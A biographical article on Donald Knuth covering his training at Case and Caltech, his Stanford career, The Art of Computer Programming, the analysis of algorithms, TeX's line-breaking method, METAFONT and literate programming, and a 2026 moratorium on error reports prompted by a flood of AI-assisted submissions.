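# Donald Knuth: His Career, His Work and How He Came to Comment on AI

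## Training, posts and honors, from Case to emeritus professor at Stanford

Donald Knuth (born 1938 in Milwaukee, Wisconsin) is an American mathematician and computer scientist, and professor emeritus at Stanford University. He founded the analysis of algorithms, which are finite, exact procedures for solving a class of problems. Researchers in this field calculate how many steps or how much memory an algorithm needs, on average and at worst. Knuth first became known for his work on compilers, programs that translate a programming language into instructions a machine can run. Most programmers know him for *The Art of Computer Programming* (TAOCP), the multi-volume work he began in 1962 and is still writing. His name now also comes up in discussions of language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. He decided in 2023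 that ChatGPT was not for him, but in December 2026 he chose Claude as the subject of a lecture.

### Case Institute of Technology, 1956–60

Knuth nearly studied music. In *Oral History of Donald Knuth* (2007), he told his Stanford colleague Edward Feigenbaum that the college that had admitted him as a music major kept stressing how easy the course would be, while Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland promised to make him work. He went to Case to study physics, half expecting to flunk out.

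An IBM 650 arrived on campus in Knuth's freshman year, and at first he could only look at it through a window. His first program in the machine's own code found the prime factors of a ten-digit number. It began with about 60 instructions, nearly all wrong, and ended with 120 or 130. He had wrongly assumed, for example, that the answer would fit on one punched card. A card had 80 columns, enough for eight ten-digit factors, but the ten-digit number 2^32 has 32 prime factors.

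A program called IT, from Carnegie Institute of Technology, really puzzled him. It took in an algebraic formula and punched out machine instructions, and he could not see how any program could do that. He read every line of the listing on a family holiday on Lake Erie and came back with ideas for improving it. About eight students then built a better compiler, RUNCIBLE, within the 650's 2,000 words of memory, and Knuth wrote the manual, which Case used as a textbook. He also described how the compiler worked in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, but did not name Bill Lynch, who had written much of the compiler with him. Readers credited Knuth with the whole team's inventions. He explained to Feigenbaum that he had left out the credits because he had known only magazines, which just report the news.

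In June 1960, Case gave Knuth a bachelor's and a master's degree on the same day, which it had never done before. The faculty vote was unanimous. Knuth played down the achievement in *Taking graduate classes at Case*, a reminiscence he recorded in 2006. He said the graduate courses were easier because Case was strict about admitting undergraduates and lax about graduate students, and he had taken many of them to leave time for other things.

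Sources disagree about the subject of these degrees. The IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Ervin Knuth* lists physics, while Stanford University's *Biographical Profile* says he studied mathematics. Knuth (2021), in *Curriculum Vitæ*, names no field. Mathematics is almost certainly correct, since Knuth told Feigenbaum that he switched to it after his sophomore year and was one of only seven mathematics majors. He had started in physics, and a compulsory welding class helped drive him out (his goggles would not fit over his glasses, and his welds fell apart under their own weight). In *Physics, welding, astronomy and mathematics*, Knuth also gave a better reason, which was that in mathematics he could finish a problem and know that he had the answer.

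In his senior year, Knuth took a class from a visiting professor, R. C. Bose, who had just helped disprove a conjecture of Euler's about Latin squares. A Latin square is a grid in which every row and every column contains each symbol once, and two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every possible pair of symbols. Bose asked whether Knuth could find orthogonal 12-by-12 squares. Knuth wrote a program and brought him the answer the next morning. Bose recommended him to Marshall Hall, a leading figure in combinatorics (the mathematics of finite arrangements) at the California Institute of Technology.

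### Burroughs and Caltech, 1960–68

Before he left for California, Knuth sold the Burroughs Corporation a compiler for the new language ALGOL. A consulting firm had offered Burroughs one for $75,000, of which about $5,000 would go to Knuth for writing it. Burroughs turned the firm down, and Knuth offered to write the compiler himself for $5,000, without procedures, the self-contained pieces of program that other parts can call. Burroughs insisted on procedures, and he asked for $5,500. By his estimate, a college professor then earned eight or nine thousand dollars a year. He drove west at a hundred miles a day, writing code in motels, and finished the compiler by Christmas.

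He stayed on as a consultant to Burroughs until 1968. To do so, he gave up fellowships from the National Science Foundation and the Woodrow Wilson Foundation, whose terms forbade outside work. A start-up company later asked him to leave graduate school and name his price for writing compilers. He said $100,000, thinking it an impossible figure, and refused when the company agreed.

Knuth worked as a mathematician on campus and a programmer off it, and at first the two kinds of work had little to do with each other. His professors at Case had told him not to dirty his hands with computers. Caltech didn't object to them, but its computing service was so slow that he did his own work at Burroughs at night. He first brought the two together in the summer of 1962, when a question about looking up names in a table turned out to need real mathematics.

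His 1963 doctoral thesis, "Finite Semifields and Projective Planes", is purely mathematical. A projective plane is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point, so no two lines are parallel. To rule out trivial cases, it must also contain four points, no three of which lie on the same line. Such a plane can be finite; the smallest has seven points and seven lines.

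One way to build a finite plane is to give its points coordinates from a number system. The system can be a field, in which, as with the fractions, one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero under the usual laws. A semifield need not satisfy all of these laws. Addition works as usual, multiplication distributes over addition from both sides, there is a 1, and a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. But multiplication need not be associative or commutative, so (ab)c may differ from a(bc), and ab may differ from ba.

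Take a finite semifield with n elements. The pairs (x, y) are the ordinary points, and the ordinary lines are the equations y = mx + b along with the verticals x = c. Now add a point at infinity for each slope m, another for the verticals, and one line through all these new points. That makes n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. To check that two points with different x-coordinates share just one line, subtract their equations:

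m(x₁ − x₂) = y₁ − y₂

Multiplying different elements by the same nonzero element always gives different products, so in a finite system every element occurs exactly once as a product, and exactly one m fits. Two lines with different slopes meet where (m − m′)x = b′ − b, which has exactly one solution x for the same reason. Neither step uses the associative law, so a semifield can replace a field. When its multiplication is non-associative, the semifield produces a less symmetric plane that no field produces.

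Knuth found a new way to represent a semifield, as a cube of coefficients aᵢⱼₖ that give the product of the ith and jth basis elements as a combination of basis elements. He showed that permuting the cube's three directions yields up to six semifields from one, and so up to six planes. He also constructed new semifields, which completed the proof that the less symmetrical planes exist for every n that is a power of two from 16 upward.

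Knuth had planned a thesis on a rare kind of combinatorial pattern. While he was searching for one, a correspondent at Princeton sent him a computer listing of solutions to a problem about finite planes, 32 of one type and 32 of another. He guessed that a rule paired the solutions of one type with those of the other, and he found it within an hour. Hall told him to write that up as his thesis and graduate. Knuth later told Feigenbaum that his thesis subject was the one area of mathematics he had never applied to computer science.

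Caltech made him an assistant professor in 1963 and an associate professor in 1966. He did his research in the time left over from teaching, consulting, editing for journals and typing TAOCP. Three pieces of that research became standard parts of computer science.

Knuth developed LR(k) parsing while drafting a chapter for the book. A parser works out the structure of a program from its string of symbols. Knuth found the most general condition under which a parser can do this efficiently from left to right, deciding as it goes and looking at most k symbols ahead. He thought the idea was too hard for a textbook and published it in 1965 so that others could work out how to explain it. The IEEE Computer Society credits Franklin DeRemer, in 1971, and others with making it practical.

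Attribute grammars define what a program means, whereas a parser finds only its structure. They attach values to each part of the program. Some values are built up from the smaller parts inside it, as the value of 1 + 2 comes from 1 and 2. Others come from its surroundings, such as the type a variable received in an earlier declaration. During a hike at Cornell in February 1967, Peter Wegner suggested combining both kinds of value. Knuth objected that this would be circular, but ten minutes later he was shouting because he saw that it did not have to be.

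The Knuth–Bendix procedure takes a set of equations as axioms, treats each as a rule for rewriting expressions in one direction, and keeps adding consequences as new rules. If it finishes, a machine can test whether two expressions must be equal by rewriting both as far as possible and comparing the results. Knuth developed the procedure in 1967 from a method that Trevor Evans had shown him while visiting Caltech. Peter Bendix, a student in Knuth's sophomore mathematics class, programmed it as a term paper. From the axioms of group theory it produced a complete set of ten rules, but from some other axioms it kept producing rules with no sign of finishing.

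### Stanford

By early 1968 Knuth could choose between Caltech, Harvard, Berkeley and Stanford. At Harvard he would have had to build a computer science department, and he wanted to do computer science rather than argue for it. Stanford already had a strong group. He also pressed Stanford to hire Robert Floyd, a pioneer of proving programs correct whom he counted among his teachers. The department gave up two other professors to make room for Knuth and Floyd. Stanford's offer reached Knuth in February, a month after the first volume of TAOCP came out. The appointment committees had worried about giving a full professorship to someone who had just turned 30, and the book reassured them.

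Some accounts date Knuth's move to Stanford to 1968 and others to 1969. His appointment began in 1968, but he spent the first year on leave in Princeton, New Jersey, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had a building on Princeton University's campus but was not part of the university. In *A year doing National Service in Princeton*, Knuth explained that he felt he owed the country a year of service, and that his kind of mathematics was useful for making and breaking codes. He spent half his time on classified work, which he has never described, even to his wife. In the other half, he and Ed Bender found out why a surprisingly simple formula counts the ways of stacking cubes in the corner of a box. Knuth likes to explain what he is doing, so the secrecy did not suit him, and he took on no more classified work. In *Moving to Stanford and wondering whether I'd made the right choice*,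 he recalled arriving at Stanford in the summer or later part of 1969.

In 1977 he became Fletcher Jones Professor of Computer Science, the first holder of an endowed chair in the subject at Stanford. He spent much of the following decade on TeX, his program for typesetting text and mathematics, which slowed his work on TAOCP. In *Back to work at Stanford and taking early retirement*, Knuth recalled estimating in 1988 that a year at the university had given him two days of progress on the book. At that rate he would be 150 before he finished. He wrote to his department chair, Nils Nilsson, asking to retire on January 1, 1990.

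The dean suggested an endowed chair whose only duty would be writing, but Knuth preferred that Stanford pay someone else to do the job he was leaving. At 52 he was too young to retire formally, so he took three years' unpaid leave under a title he chose himself, Professor of The Art of Computer Programming. He became emeritus in 1993, at 55.

Sources disagree on when Knuth retired because he took leave before becoming emeritus. The Stanford University Archives' *Guide to the Donald E. Knuth papers SC0097* (2018) gives 1992, the last year of his leave, and Stanford Engineering's *Donald Knuth* gives 1993, when his emeritus title began. His regular teaching and committee work had ended at the start of 1990. In *Retirement*, Knuth estimated that the remaining work on TAOCP would take at least 20 years full time, and described a life without conferences or appointments, concentrating on one subject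 at a time. He kept giving occasional public lectures, the "Computer Musings", to make up for the classes he no longer taught. He also takes no more doctoral students. He stopped at 28, a number he likes because it is perfect, meaning that it equals the sum of its smaller divisors (1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14).

### The Turing Award and other honors

The ACM gave Knuth its Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, in 1974, when he was 36. The citation, which appears with his award lecture, *Computer Programming as an Art* (1974), names his contributions to the analysis of algorithms and the design of programming languages. It gives most weight to his series *The Art of Computer Programming*, which teachers had been building their courses around, and credits the books with "an organizing influence" on the whole subject. Only three of the seven planned volumes were in print at the time.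 Bernard Galler, who chaired the award committee, remarked that vocabulary, examples and algorithms from Knuth's writing had begun to appear in discussions in almost every area of the field.

Three years earlier the ACM had made him the first winner of its Grace Murray Hopper Award, a prize for people early in their careers. Like the Turing Award, the National Medal of Science for 1979, which President Carter presented in January 1980, recognized both his research and his books. According to NSF's *Donald E. Knuth*, the medal was for his work on the analysis and design of efficient algorithms and for books that "codified fundamental knowledge at the core of computer programming". Neither award's citation mentions typesetting, which he had not taken up in 1974 and had only recently begun by 1979. In 1996 the Inamori Foundation in Japan awarded him the Kyoto Prize for Advanced Technology, which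 came with 50 million yen, compared with $1,000 for the Turing Award.

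## The Art of Computer Programming and the analysis of algorithms

### From one book on compilers to seven volumes

In January 1962, a representative of the publisher Addison-Wesley asked Knuth, then in his second year of graduate school, to write a book on writing compilers. The suggestion came from Richard Varga, a mathematician at Case who advised the company, according to *The Dawn of Rigour in the Art of Programming*, Sengupta and Rao's profile and interview in the Indian mathematics magazine *Bhāvanā*. Knuth wrote down twelve chapter titles the same day. He told Feigenbaum that he saw himself as a journalist. He thought that perhaps four other people could have written the book, but that each would have favored his own methods, while he had no such bias.

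He soon had one, because he kept discovering things that were not in the literature. He also asked whether he could treat a few subjects more fully than a compiler writer needed, and Addison-Wesley told him to go ahead. By 1965 or early 1966 (he gave Feigenbaum both dates) he had about 3,000 handwritten pages covering all twelve chapters. He still thought this was one book because he assumed five typed pages would fit on one printed page. When he sent in Chapter 1, the publisher told him the true figure was one and a half. Knuth didn't believe it until he typed out part of his old calculus textbook and found that the publisher was right, which meant the book would run to about 2,000 pages.

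On a visit to Boston, Knuth saw the words "Terrific cost bind" in notes his editor at Addison-Wesley had made for a meeting with the company's bosses. The publisher considered three volumes, sent Chapter 1 to a dozen readers, who liked it, and then decided that seven of the twelve chapters would sell. It fitted the other five around those and announced a seven-volume set in about 1966. Volume 1 came out in January 1968. Volume 2 ran late because a bleeding ulcer put Knuth in the hospital in May 1967, when he was halfway through an exercise on greatest common divisors that is listed in the index under "brute force".

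### Linear probing

Knuth's interest in analyzing algorithms came from a summer job. In 1962 he and Bill Lynch wrote a FORTRAN compiler for Univac, for which he was paid $15,000. A compiler keeps a table of the programmer's variable names and looks up each name it meets. Theirs computed a number from the name, say from 1 to 1,000, and looked in that slot of the table. If a different name was there, it tried each following slot until it found either the right name or an empty slot. An empty slot meant that the name was not in the table, because the compiler would have stored it there. This method is called linear probing.

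Knuth had heard that a student of the Princeton probability theorist William Feller had tried and failed to work out how fast linear probing was. Knuth solved the problem in a day. The analysis is difficult because full slots form clumps. Suppose five slots in a row are full and the next is empty. A new name that starts at any of these six slots ends up in the empty one, so the clump has six chances to grow. An empty slot that follows another empty slot is filled only by a name that starts there. Long clumps therefore grow fastest, and they also merge with each other.

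Let α be the fraction of slots that are full. In a large table, the average number of slots the program examines is

½(1 + 1/(1−α)) if the name is in the table, and

½(1 + 1/(1−α)²) if it is not.

The second formula is the hard one, because it depends on all the ways in which clumps can form. The first follows from it. To find a stored name, the program retraces the steps it took when it put the name there, and at that time the name was absent and the table was emptier. The cost of finding a typical stored name is therefore the average of the second formula over every earlier state of the table, from empty to α:

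(1/α) ∫₀^α ½(1 + 1/(1−x)²) dx = ½(1 + 1/(1−α))

In a half-full table (α = 0.5), a search examines 1.5 slots on average if the name is present and 2.5 if it is absent. At α = 0.9, the averages are 5.5 and 50.5. If each slot examined had an independent 90% chance of being full, a search for an absent name would examine only 10 slots on average, so most of the 50.5 comes from full slots clumping together.

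A programmer can use this to decide how much memory to set aside. Suppose the table must hold 90,000 names. With 100,000 slots, the program examines about 50 of them to find that a name is missing. With 180,000 slots it examines 2.5, so 80% more memory makes that search 20 times faster. Doubling the table again would save only about one more slot. A programmer who knew only that the method worked would have no way to choose between these sizes, and testing the program on a half-empty table would not reveal how slow it becomes when the table is nearly full.

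Knuth realized that many other algorithms would raise mathematical questions like this one, enough for a lifetime of research. He reorganized his book around measuring how good each method was, for example by showing that one was 3.1 times better than another. He had no name for this kind of work until the fall of 1967, when someone at a mathematics conference in Santa Barbara asked what he did. At the time, people divided computer science into numerical analysis, artificial intelligence and programming languages, and none of these described his main interest. As he told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, he decided to call his work the analysis of algorithms.

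Knuth asked Addison-Wesley to title the book *The Analysis of Algorithms*, but the publisher said it would never sell. He used the name for lectures at international congresses in 1970 and 1971, and by the late 1970s reviewing journals had a category for it. When people asked him what the name meant, he would say it meant whatever he was interested in.

### MIX, the exercises and the history

TAOCP usually gives an algorithm as a list of numbered steps in English, often followed by a program. In the first three volumes the programs are for MIX, a computer that Knuth invented because real machines were changing faster than he could write. He based it on typical computers of 1962. Its name is the Roman numeral for 1009, the average of 16 real machines' model numbers. Programs for MIX are in assembly language, which closely follows the machine's own instructions. Knuth wrote a simulator in 1963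 to run them, and used it to teach a class at Caltech.

Each MIX instruction takes a fixed amount of time. An addition takes two units and a multiplication ten. Knuth works out how many times each instruction runs, multiplies by its cost and adds up the results. Some of these counts depend on the data, and this is where the mathematics comes in. An early example in Volume 1 finds the largest of n numbers by going through them and remembering the largest so far. It always makes n − 1 comparisons, but it may replace the remembered number anywhere from 0 to n − 1 times. If the numbers are in random order, the kth one is the largest of the first k with probability 1/k, so the average number of replacements is

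1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

A search for the largest of a thousand numbers in random order replaces its current maximum about 6.5 times on average, although the worst case is 999. Speeding up the comparison would therefore usually help more than speeding up the replacement.

An obvious complaint is that hardly anyone writes assembly language now, and that readers must learn an imaginary machine before they can follow the programs. Knuth himself called MIX "quite obsolete" in the 1997 edition of Volume 1. Instruction counts have also become a poorer guide to running time. A modern processor fetches memory in blocks, so the next slot in linear probing has often been loaded already, and reading 50 neighboring slots takes much less time than reading 50 scattered ones.

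Knuth replied to the complaint when he introduced MIX's successor, MMIX (2009 in Roman numerals), which has the simple, uniform instructions of more recent processors. He wanted to show how things like recursion work inside a machine, and he thought that people with no idea of the hardware write rather strange programs. He added that if he had used a high-level language, he would have started with a version of ALGOL and then had to rewrite everything in Pascal, C, C++ and Java. Readers who disagree can skip the machine-language parts.

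He is surely right about the languages. On hardware, his case is stronger for MMIX than for MIX. His MMIX simulator can imitate different memory speeds and processor designs, so it can be used to study effects that a simple count misses. In *Twenty Questions for Donald Knuth* (2014), he called the simulator the toughest programming task he had ever faced. But Volumes 1–3 still use MIX, which dates from the 1960s. On his web page *The Art of Computer Programming (TAOCP)*, Knuth says that MMIX will replace MIX in the next editions of those volumes, which he will prepare after finishing Volume 5. Until then, readers can use a 200-page supplement in which Martin Ruckert translated every MIX program into MMIX.

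Knuth rates the exercises from 0 to 50. A 10 should take a minute, a 20 perhaps a quarter of an hour, and a 40 would make a term project. A 50 is a research problem that nobody has solved. Knuth rated Fermat's Last Theorem 50 until Andrew Wiles proved it, then lowered the rating to 45. Most exercises have answers at the back, and some of the answers contain original research. In the 1960s Knuth often didn't write papers about his smaller discoveries, because he expected the book to come out soon.

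He also goes back to original sources for the history of each subject. He told Feigenbaum that he had just found orthogonal Latin squares in a North African text from the 13th or 14th century, when the earliest previously known example dated from 1724. His interest was partly tactical, since he argued in a 1972 article on Babylonian mathematics, quoted by Sengupta and Rao, that showing computer science's deep historical roots would help make it respectable.

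### Why "art"?

In his 1974 Turing lecture, *Computer Programming as an Art*, Knuth defended calling programming an art. Many computer scientists hoped it would stop being an art and become a science. Knuth agreed that it should become more scientific. Fifteen years earlier, he said, programmers "just fiddled with a program" until they thought it worked, whereas by 1974 they could in principle prove it correct. But he rejected the idea that a field outgrows being an art.

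Knuth started with the word "art", which comes from a Latin word for skill. The Greek equivalent gave us "technology". In this sense, medicine and engineering are arts that apply scientific knowledge. He then proposed that science is whatever we understand well enough to teach to a computer, and that everything else we do is an art. Science advances whenever someone automates part of an art, but nobody knows how to automate most of what people do, including most of programming.

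But he mainly meant art in the aesthetic sense. He thought that writing a program could be like composing poetry or music, and that programmers who saw themselves as artists would enjoy their work more and do it better. He liked programs that achieve a lot with very little memory, and he urged designers of programming tools to make them a pleasure to use. He also warned that "premature optimization is the root of all evil". Counting instructions helps programmers avoid this by showing which parts of a program are worth optimizing, as in the example of the largest number.

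Knuth's argument from the history of the word "art" is sound but proves little, since almost any skilled trade is an art in that sense. His claim that artists make better programmers is more interesting, and he based it mostly on his own experience.

### What exists and what remains unwritten

| Volume | Subject | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fundamental algorithms | Published 1968, third edition 1997 |
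| 2 | Random numbers and arithmetic | Published 1969, third edition 1997 |
| 3 | Sorting and searching | Published 1973, second edition 1998 |
| 4A | Combinatorial algorithms, part 1 | Published 2011, 883 pages |
| 4B | Combinatorial algorithms, part 2 | Published 2022, 714 pages |
| 4C | Combinatorial algorithms, part 3 | First third in paperback (2025), some later drafts online |
| 5 | Syntactic algorithms, including parsing | Planned |
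| 6 | Theory of context-free languages | Planned |
| 7 | Compiler techniques | Planned |

Volume 4A came out 38 years after Volume 3, partly because Knuth was working on typesetting and partly because the subject of Volume 4 had outgrown his plan. Combinatorial algorithms search for arrangements that meet given conditions, such as a timetable without clashes. Knuth put a chapter on them in his 1962 outline because he thought they were the most fun, though almost nothing was known about them at the time. Researchers then produced many new ideas, any one of which might make a program run a million times faster. In the interview excerpts printed by Communications of the ACM, Knuth said he had been "scared stiff" that he could no longer write the volume. The chapter took up fewer than 100 pages of the 1965 draft, but Volumes 4A and 4B cover only part of it in almost 1,600 pages.

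Knuth now publishes new material first as fascicles, paperback instalments that he later merges into a hardcover volume. Fascicle 7, *Constraint Satisfaction*, came out in February 2025 and is the first third of Volume 4C. In a constraint satisfaction problem, each variable must receive a value from a list so that all the conditions hold. One example is coloring a map so that no two neighboring countries share a color. A program can solve such problems by backtracking: it tries a value for one variable, rules out conflicting values for the others, and undoes the choice when it reaches a dead end.

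This requires a quick way to remove values and put them back. One method in the fascicle keeps the remaining values at the front of a list and counts them. To remove a value, the program swaps it with the last remaining one and lowers the count by one. To restore everything removed after a certain point, it resets the count to its value at that point. Knuth (2026) says in *Recent News* that this technique, "dancing cells", often beats the "dancing links" of Volume 4B. The fascicle also has nearly 500 exercises.

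He has put drafts online for the rest of 4C, covering puzzles and Hamiltonian paths and cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once, and a problem about such cycles later led him to Claude. The plan for Volume 4 also includes shortest paths, network flows, methods for finding nearly optimal solutions, and a further chapter on recursion.

Knuth's web page lists Volume 5 as "in preparation", but *Donald Knuth, Near The End* (hiblick, 2026), a blogger's account of Knuth's December 2026 lecture, says he has not started Volumes 5, 6 or 7. Both can be true, since he drafted all twelve chapters in the 1960s but would have to rewrite them. After Volume 5, he intends to revise Volumes 1–3 and condense the first five volumes into a single book. He will write Volumes 6 and 7 only if what he wants to say is still relevant and nobody else has said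 it. The book on compilers that Addison-Wesley asked for in 1962 would therefore come last, and he may never write it.

### Errors, rewards and the 2026 moratorium

Knuth pays $2.56 to the first person who finds an error in one of his books. That is 256 cents, or one "hexadecimal dollar", because 256 is written as 100 in base 16. A significant suggestion earns 32 cents. He used to send real checks, which many people framed instead of cashing. Checks show the account number, and he stopped sending them in 2008 after fraud forced him to close three accounts. Recipients now get a certificate of deposit at the fictional Bank of San Serriffe.

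Knuth corrects the errors in new printings and posts lists of the changes. He told Web of Stories that the late-1990s editions of Volumes 1–3 included about 20 years of corrections. The lists of main changes for those editions come to 331 pages. The lists from then until 2011 come to 143 pages, and those for 2011–2021 come to 54, apparently because fewer mistakes remained.

Nobody had reported errors in some of the hardest exercises in Volumes 4B and 4C, and Knuth suspected that nobody had checked them carefully. He asked readers to write to him if they had studied one of these exercises and believed it was completely correct.

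In 2026, readers began checking Knuth's books with language models. The only figures come from *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), a press account of his December lecture. According to Faisal, the surge in error reports began in about May. Knuth received emails listing 17 errors, then 91, then more than 200, and on some days as many as 300 reports arrived. In one case, an AI agent found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested a fix.

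Knuth then announced that he would not look at any report submitted after November 25, 2026, until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) explains that reports were arriving faster than he could read them. He insists on verifying each one himself because he wants to take personal responsibility for getting everything right. He also found, from a random sample, that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors others had already sent in. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes the books contain, and an up-to-date list would let readers check whether an error is already known.

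Faisal writes that Knuth has suspended the reward. In the notice, Knuth calls the new policy temporary and doesn't mention the reward, but nobody can collect the $2.56 while he isn't reading error reports. The notice has a space for listing the books whose errors he is ready to hear about again, and he has listed none so far.

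## TeX, METAFONT and literate programming

Knuth set TAOCP aside in 1977 because he could not stand the look of its new pages. Printers had set the first editions in hot metal. In the 1970s they switched to phototypesetting, which projects letters onto film, and the publisher had his text reset this way. Knuth told Feigenbaum that the subscripts no longer matched the large letters and that the spacing was very bad.

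On February 1, 1977, Knuth saw the proofs of a textbook on artificial intelligence by Patrick Winston. A digital machine had printed them as patterns of tiny dots, and he could see no difference from real type. Choosing which dots to print was a programming problem. Within two weeks he had given up a sabbatical in Chile, where he had planned to write Volume 4, and decided to stay at Stanford and work on typesetting. He thought it would take a year. *The Errors of TeX* (Knuth, 1989) dates the end of the work to May 21, 1986.

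### From a one-year project to five volumes

Knuth began designing TeX on May 5, 1977, and drafted the language in two all-night sessions. He collected excerpts from TAOCP that covered everything he needed, then asked himself how his secretary, Phyllis Winkler, would like to type them. A TeX file is therefore ordinary text with commands mixed in. To print the square root of x, for example, an author types \sqrt x between dollar signs. The program works like a compiler but produces words on a page instead of machine instructions.

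Knuth left the specification with two graduate students, Frank Liang and Michael Plass, and flew to China. By mid-September they had about 15% of the language running, and he wondered why such good students had done so little. When he started writing the program himself, he ran into an unanswered question about every 15 minutes and decided that they had worked a miracle.

Knuth concluded that whoever designs a new kind of system must also write the program, be its first serious user and write the manual. While typing Volume 2 into TeX, he thought of an improvement about every six pages, and he continued at much the same rate while writing the manual. This is good evidence that designers should use what they design, but weaker evidence that nobody else could have written the code, since Knuth also told Feigenbaum that he is "very bad at delegating".

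The first version of TeX ran on the computer of Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Knuth wrote it in SAIL, a language that few other machines could run, and he wrote out the whole program on paper before testing any of it. Debugging took 18 days in March 1978. Other people were using TeX by August, and it spread faster than he had expected.

When his new edition of Volume 2 arrived in January 1981, he "burned with disappointment". He had designed the letters himself, and although they had looked reasonable on coarse proofs, they looked wrong in the finished book. In April 1982 he spent about 16 hours a day revising them with Richard Southall, a professor of type design. He had also started rewriting TeX in August 1981, so that it would run on many kinds of computer and other people could maintain it without him. He held a coming-of-age party for the new program in December 1983.

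The results fill the five volumes of *Computers and Typesetting*, dated 1984 to 1986. Two are manuals, two contain the complete programs of TeX and METAFONT, and one contains Knuth's typefaces. During those years he taught in only 13 of 21 academic quarters.

### How TeX breaks a paragraph into lines

The best-known part of TeX determines where each line of a paragraph should end. Knuth and Plass worked out the method in 1977 and published an improved version in 1981. The method treats a paragraph as a row of boxes, usually words, whose widths are fixed. The spaces between them, which Knuth called glue, can stretch or shrink. A normal space in 10-point type is about 3.3 points wide, and it can stretch to 5 points without looking bad and shrink to 2.2.

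To make the right margin straight, TeX stretches or shrinks all the spaces in a line in proportion. Let r be the fraction of the available stretch or shrink that the line uses. TeX then calculates

badness ≈ 100r³

cost = (10 + badness)²

Because of the cube, small adjustments add almost no demerits and large ones add a great many. The 10 discourages unnecessary lines, because even a perfect line gets 100 demerits. Users can change this default, and the 1981 paper used 1 instead.

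Suppose there are two ways to set the same two lines. The first leaves the spaces in the upper line alone (r = 0) and uses all the stretch in the lower one (r = 1), for a total of 100 + 12,100 = 12,200 demerits. The second uses half the stretch in each line. Each line then has a badness of 12, since TeX rounds 12.5 down, and receives 484 demerits, for a total of 968. A method that works line by line chooses the perfect upper line and then has to accept the fully stretched lower one. TeX compares the totals and chooses the two slightly loose lines.

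The algorithm cannot try every combination of line breaks, because a paragraph with 100 possible breaks has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Instead it looks for the best sequence of breaks, as one might look for the shortest road between two towns. *Knuth & Plass line-breaking Revisited*, a programmer's account of the method, works through an example from the 1981 paper, the opening of the Grimms' "The Frog King".

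The first line can end after "a", which gives 2,209 demerits, or after "king", which gives 1,521 (these figures use the older constant). In either case, the second line can end after "so". The total is then 2,209 + 5,329 = 7,538 by way of "a" and 1,521 + 3,136 = 4,657 by way of "king". TeX keeps the route to "so" with fewer demerits and discards the other, because whatever follows "so" will add the same number to both.

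But the second line can also end one word earlier, after "was", if the first line ends after "a". This second line fits almost perfectly and adds only 4 demerits, for a total of 2,213. A line-by-line method would never find this option, because it would already have ended the first line after "king", which looked better. TeX keeps both possible sequences of breaks. When it reaches the end of the paragraph, it picks the complete sequence with the fewest demerits and traces it back to the beginning.

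TeX tries to set a paragraph without hyphenating any words before it looks for places to divide them. It also gives some breaks a penalty, such as those after a hyphen. Knuth at first added the penalty to a line's badness and squared the sum. With a hyphen penalty of 100, this formula chose a perfect line ending in a hyphen and a second line of badness 100 over a line of badness 50 ending in a hyphen and a perfect second line, although the first pair looks much worse. He fixed this by squaring the penalty separately.

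The other refinement discourages neighboring lines with very different spacing. TeX sorts lines into four classes, from tight to very loose, and adds 10,000 to the demerits, the score it tries to minimize, if two neighbors are more than one class apart. In a log that Thomas (2005) posted in *Line-breaking algorithm*, a very loose line with a badness of 958 received 947,024 demerits instead of the formula's 937,024 because the line above it was tight. Since the demerits of a line now depend partly on the class of the line before it, TeX stores the best route to each break for each class.

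Four classes are rather few. Verna (2025), in *Towards More Homogeneous Paragraphs*, showed a paragraph that TeX set loosely at the top and tightly at the bottom, with only one pair of lines receiving the extra demerits. He replaced the fixed 10,000 demerits with a number that grows with the difference in spacing between adjacent lines. He tested two versions of this change on "The Frog King" at 379 widths and on 1,279 paragraphs of *Moby-Dick*. Both versions chose the same breaks as the original in 43% of the "Frog King" settings and 64% of the *Moby-Dick* paragraphs. Knuth's formula can be improved, but more than 40 years later researchers are still adjusting his method rather than replacing it.

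### METAFONT and Computer Modern

TeX uses only the dimensions of each letter. Knuth wrote METAFONT to draw the letters themselves. He began it in May 1977, within days of drafting TeX's design, when typesetting still seemed easy to him. In 45 days he had 25 lowercase letters he liked. The last, the S, took three more days and some new mathematics.

A METAFONT program describes a letter as the path of a pen through certain points. The programmer can specify those points with equations, such as one that places a point halfway between two others, and METAFONT solves for their positions. Widths and heights can be parameters instead of fixed numbers. If the programs for h, m and n all use the same parameter for the thickness of a vertical stroke, increasing it makes all three letters bolder. Other parameters control features such as the height of lowercase letters and the length of serifs, the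 small strokes at the ends of the main ones.

Knuth used METAFONT to make Computer Modern, which he modeled on the Monotype face in the original TAOCP. It has 62 parameters, and different settings turn the same letter programs into roman, bold, sans-serif and typewriter styles. The settings also adjust the proportions for small sizes, where letters need to be relatively wider to stay readable. Computer Modern is TeX's default, so anyone who has read a mathematics paper has probably seen it.

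Very few professional type designers took up METAFONT. They judge a letter by eye and correct its outline, whereas Knuth asked them to describe it in equations and foresee how it should change with each of dozens of parameters. He later conceded that it was too much to ask artists to become mathematicians. Hermann Zapf, one of the century's leading type designers, worked with Knuth on a typeface called Euler, but Zapf drew the letters by hand and people at Stanford turned the drawings into METAFONT programs. The industry also settled on fonts stored as outlines, which a printer can scale to any size, while METAFONT produced a separate pattern of dots for each size and printer.

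In 1982 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the more basic objection that no finite set of parameters could cover every possible letter A, because a designer can always invent one that needs a new parameter. He is right, but Knuth needed only a few dozen matching fonts for Computer Modern, and the parameters worked for those. Variable fonts, which appeared in 2016, similarly let users adjust weight or width continuously, but the software blends outlines that a designer has drawn, so nobody has to write equations.

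### WEB and literate programming

Knuth intended to publish all of the new TeX, so people had to be able to read it. He had been working since 1979 on a way to print programs nicely, and in 1981 he replaced it with a system called WEB, in which a program is written as an explanation for human readers. He named this approach literate programming. He told Feigenbaum that literate programming was the greatest spin-off of the TeX project and that he could no longer imagine programming any other way.

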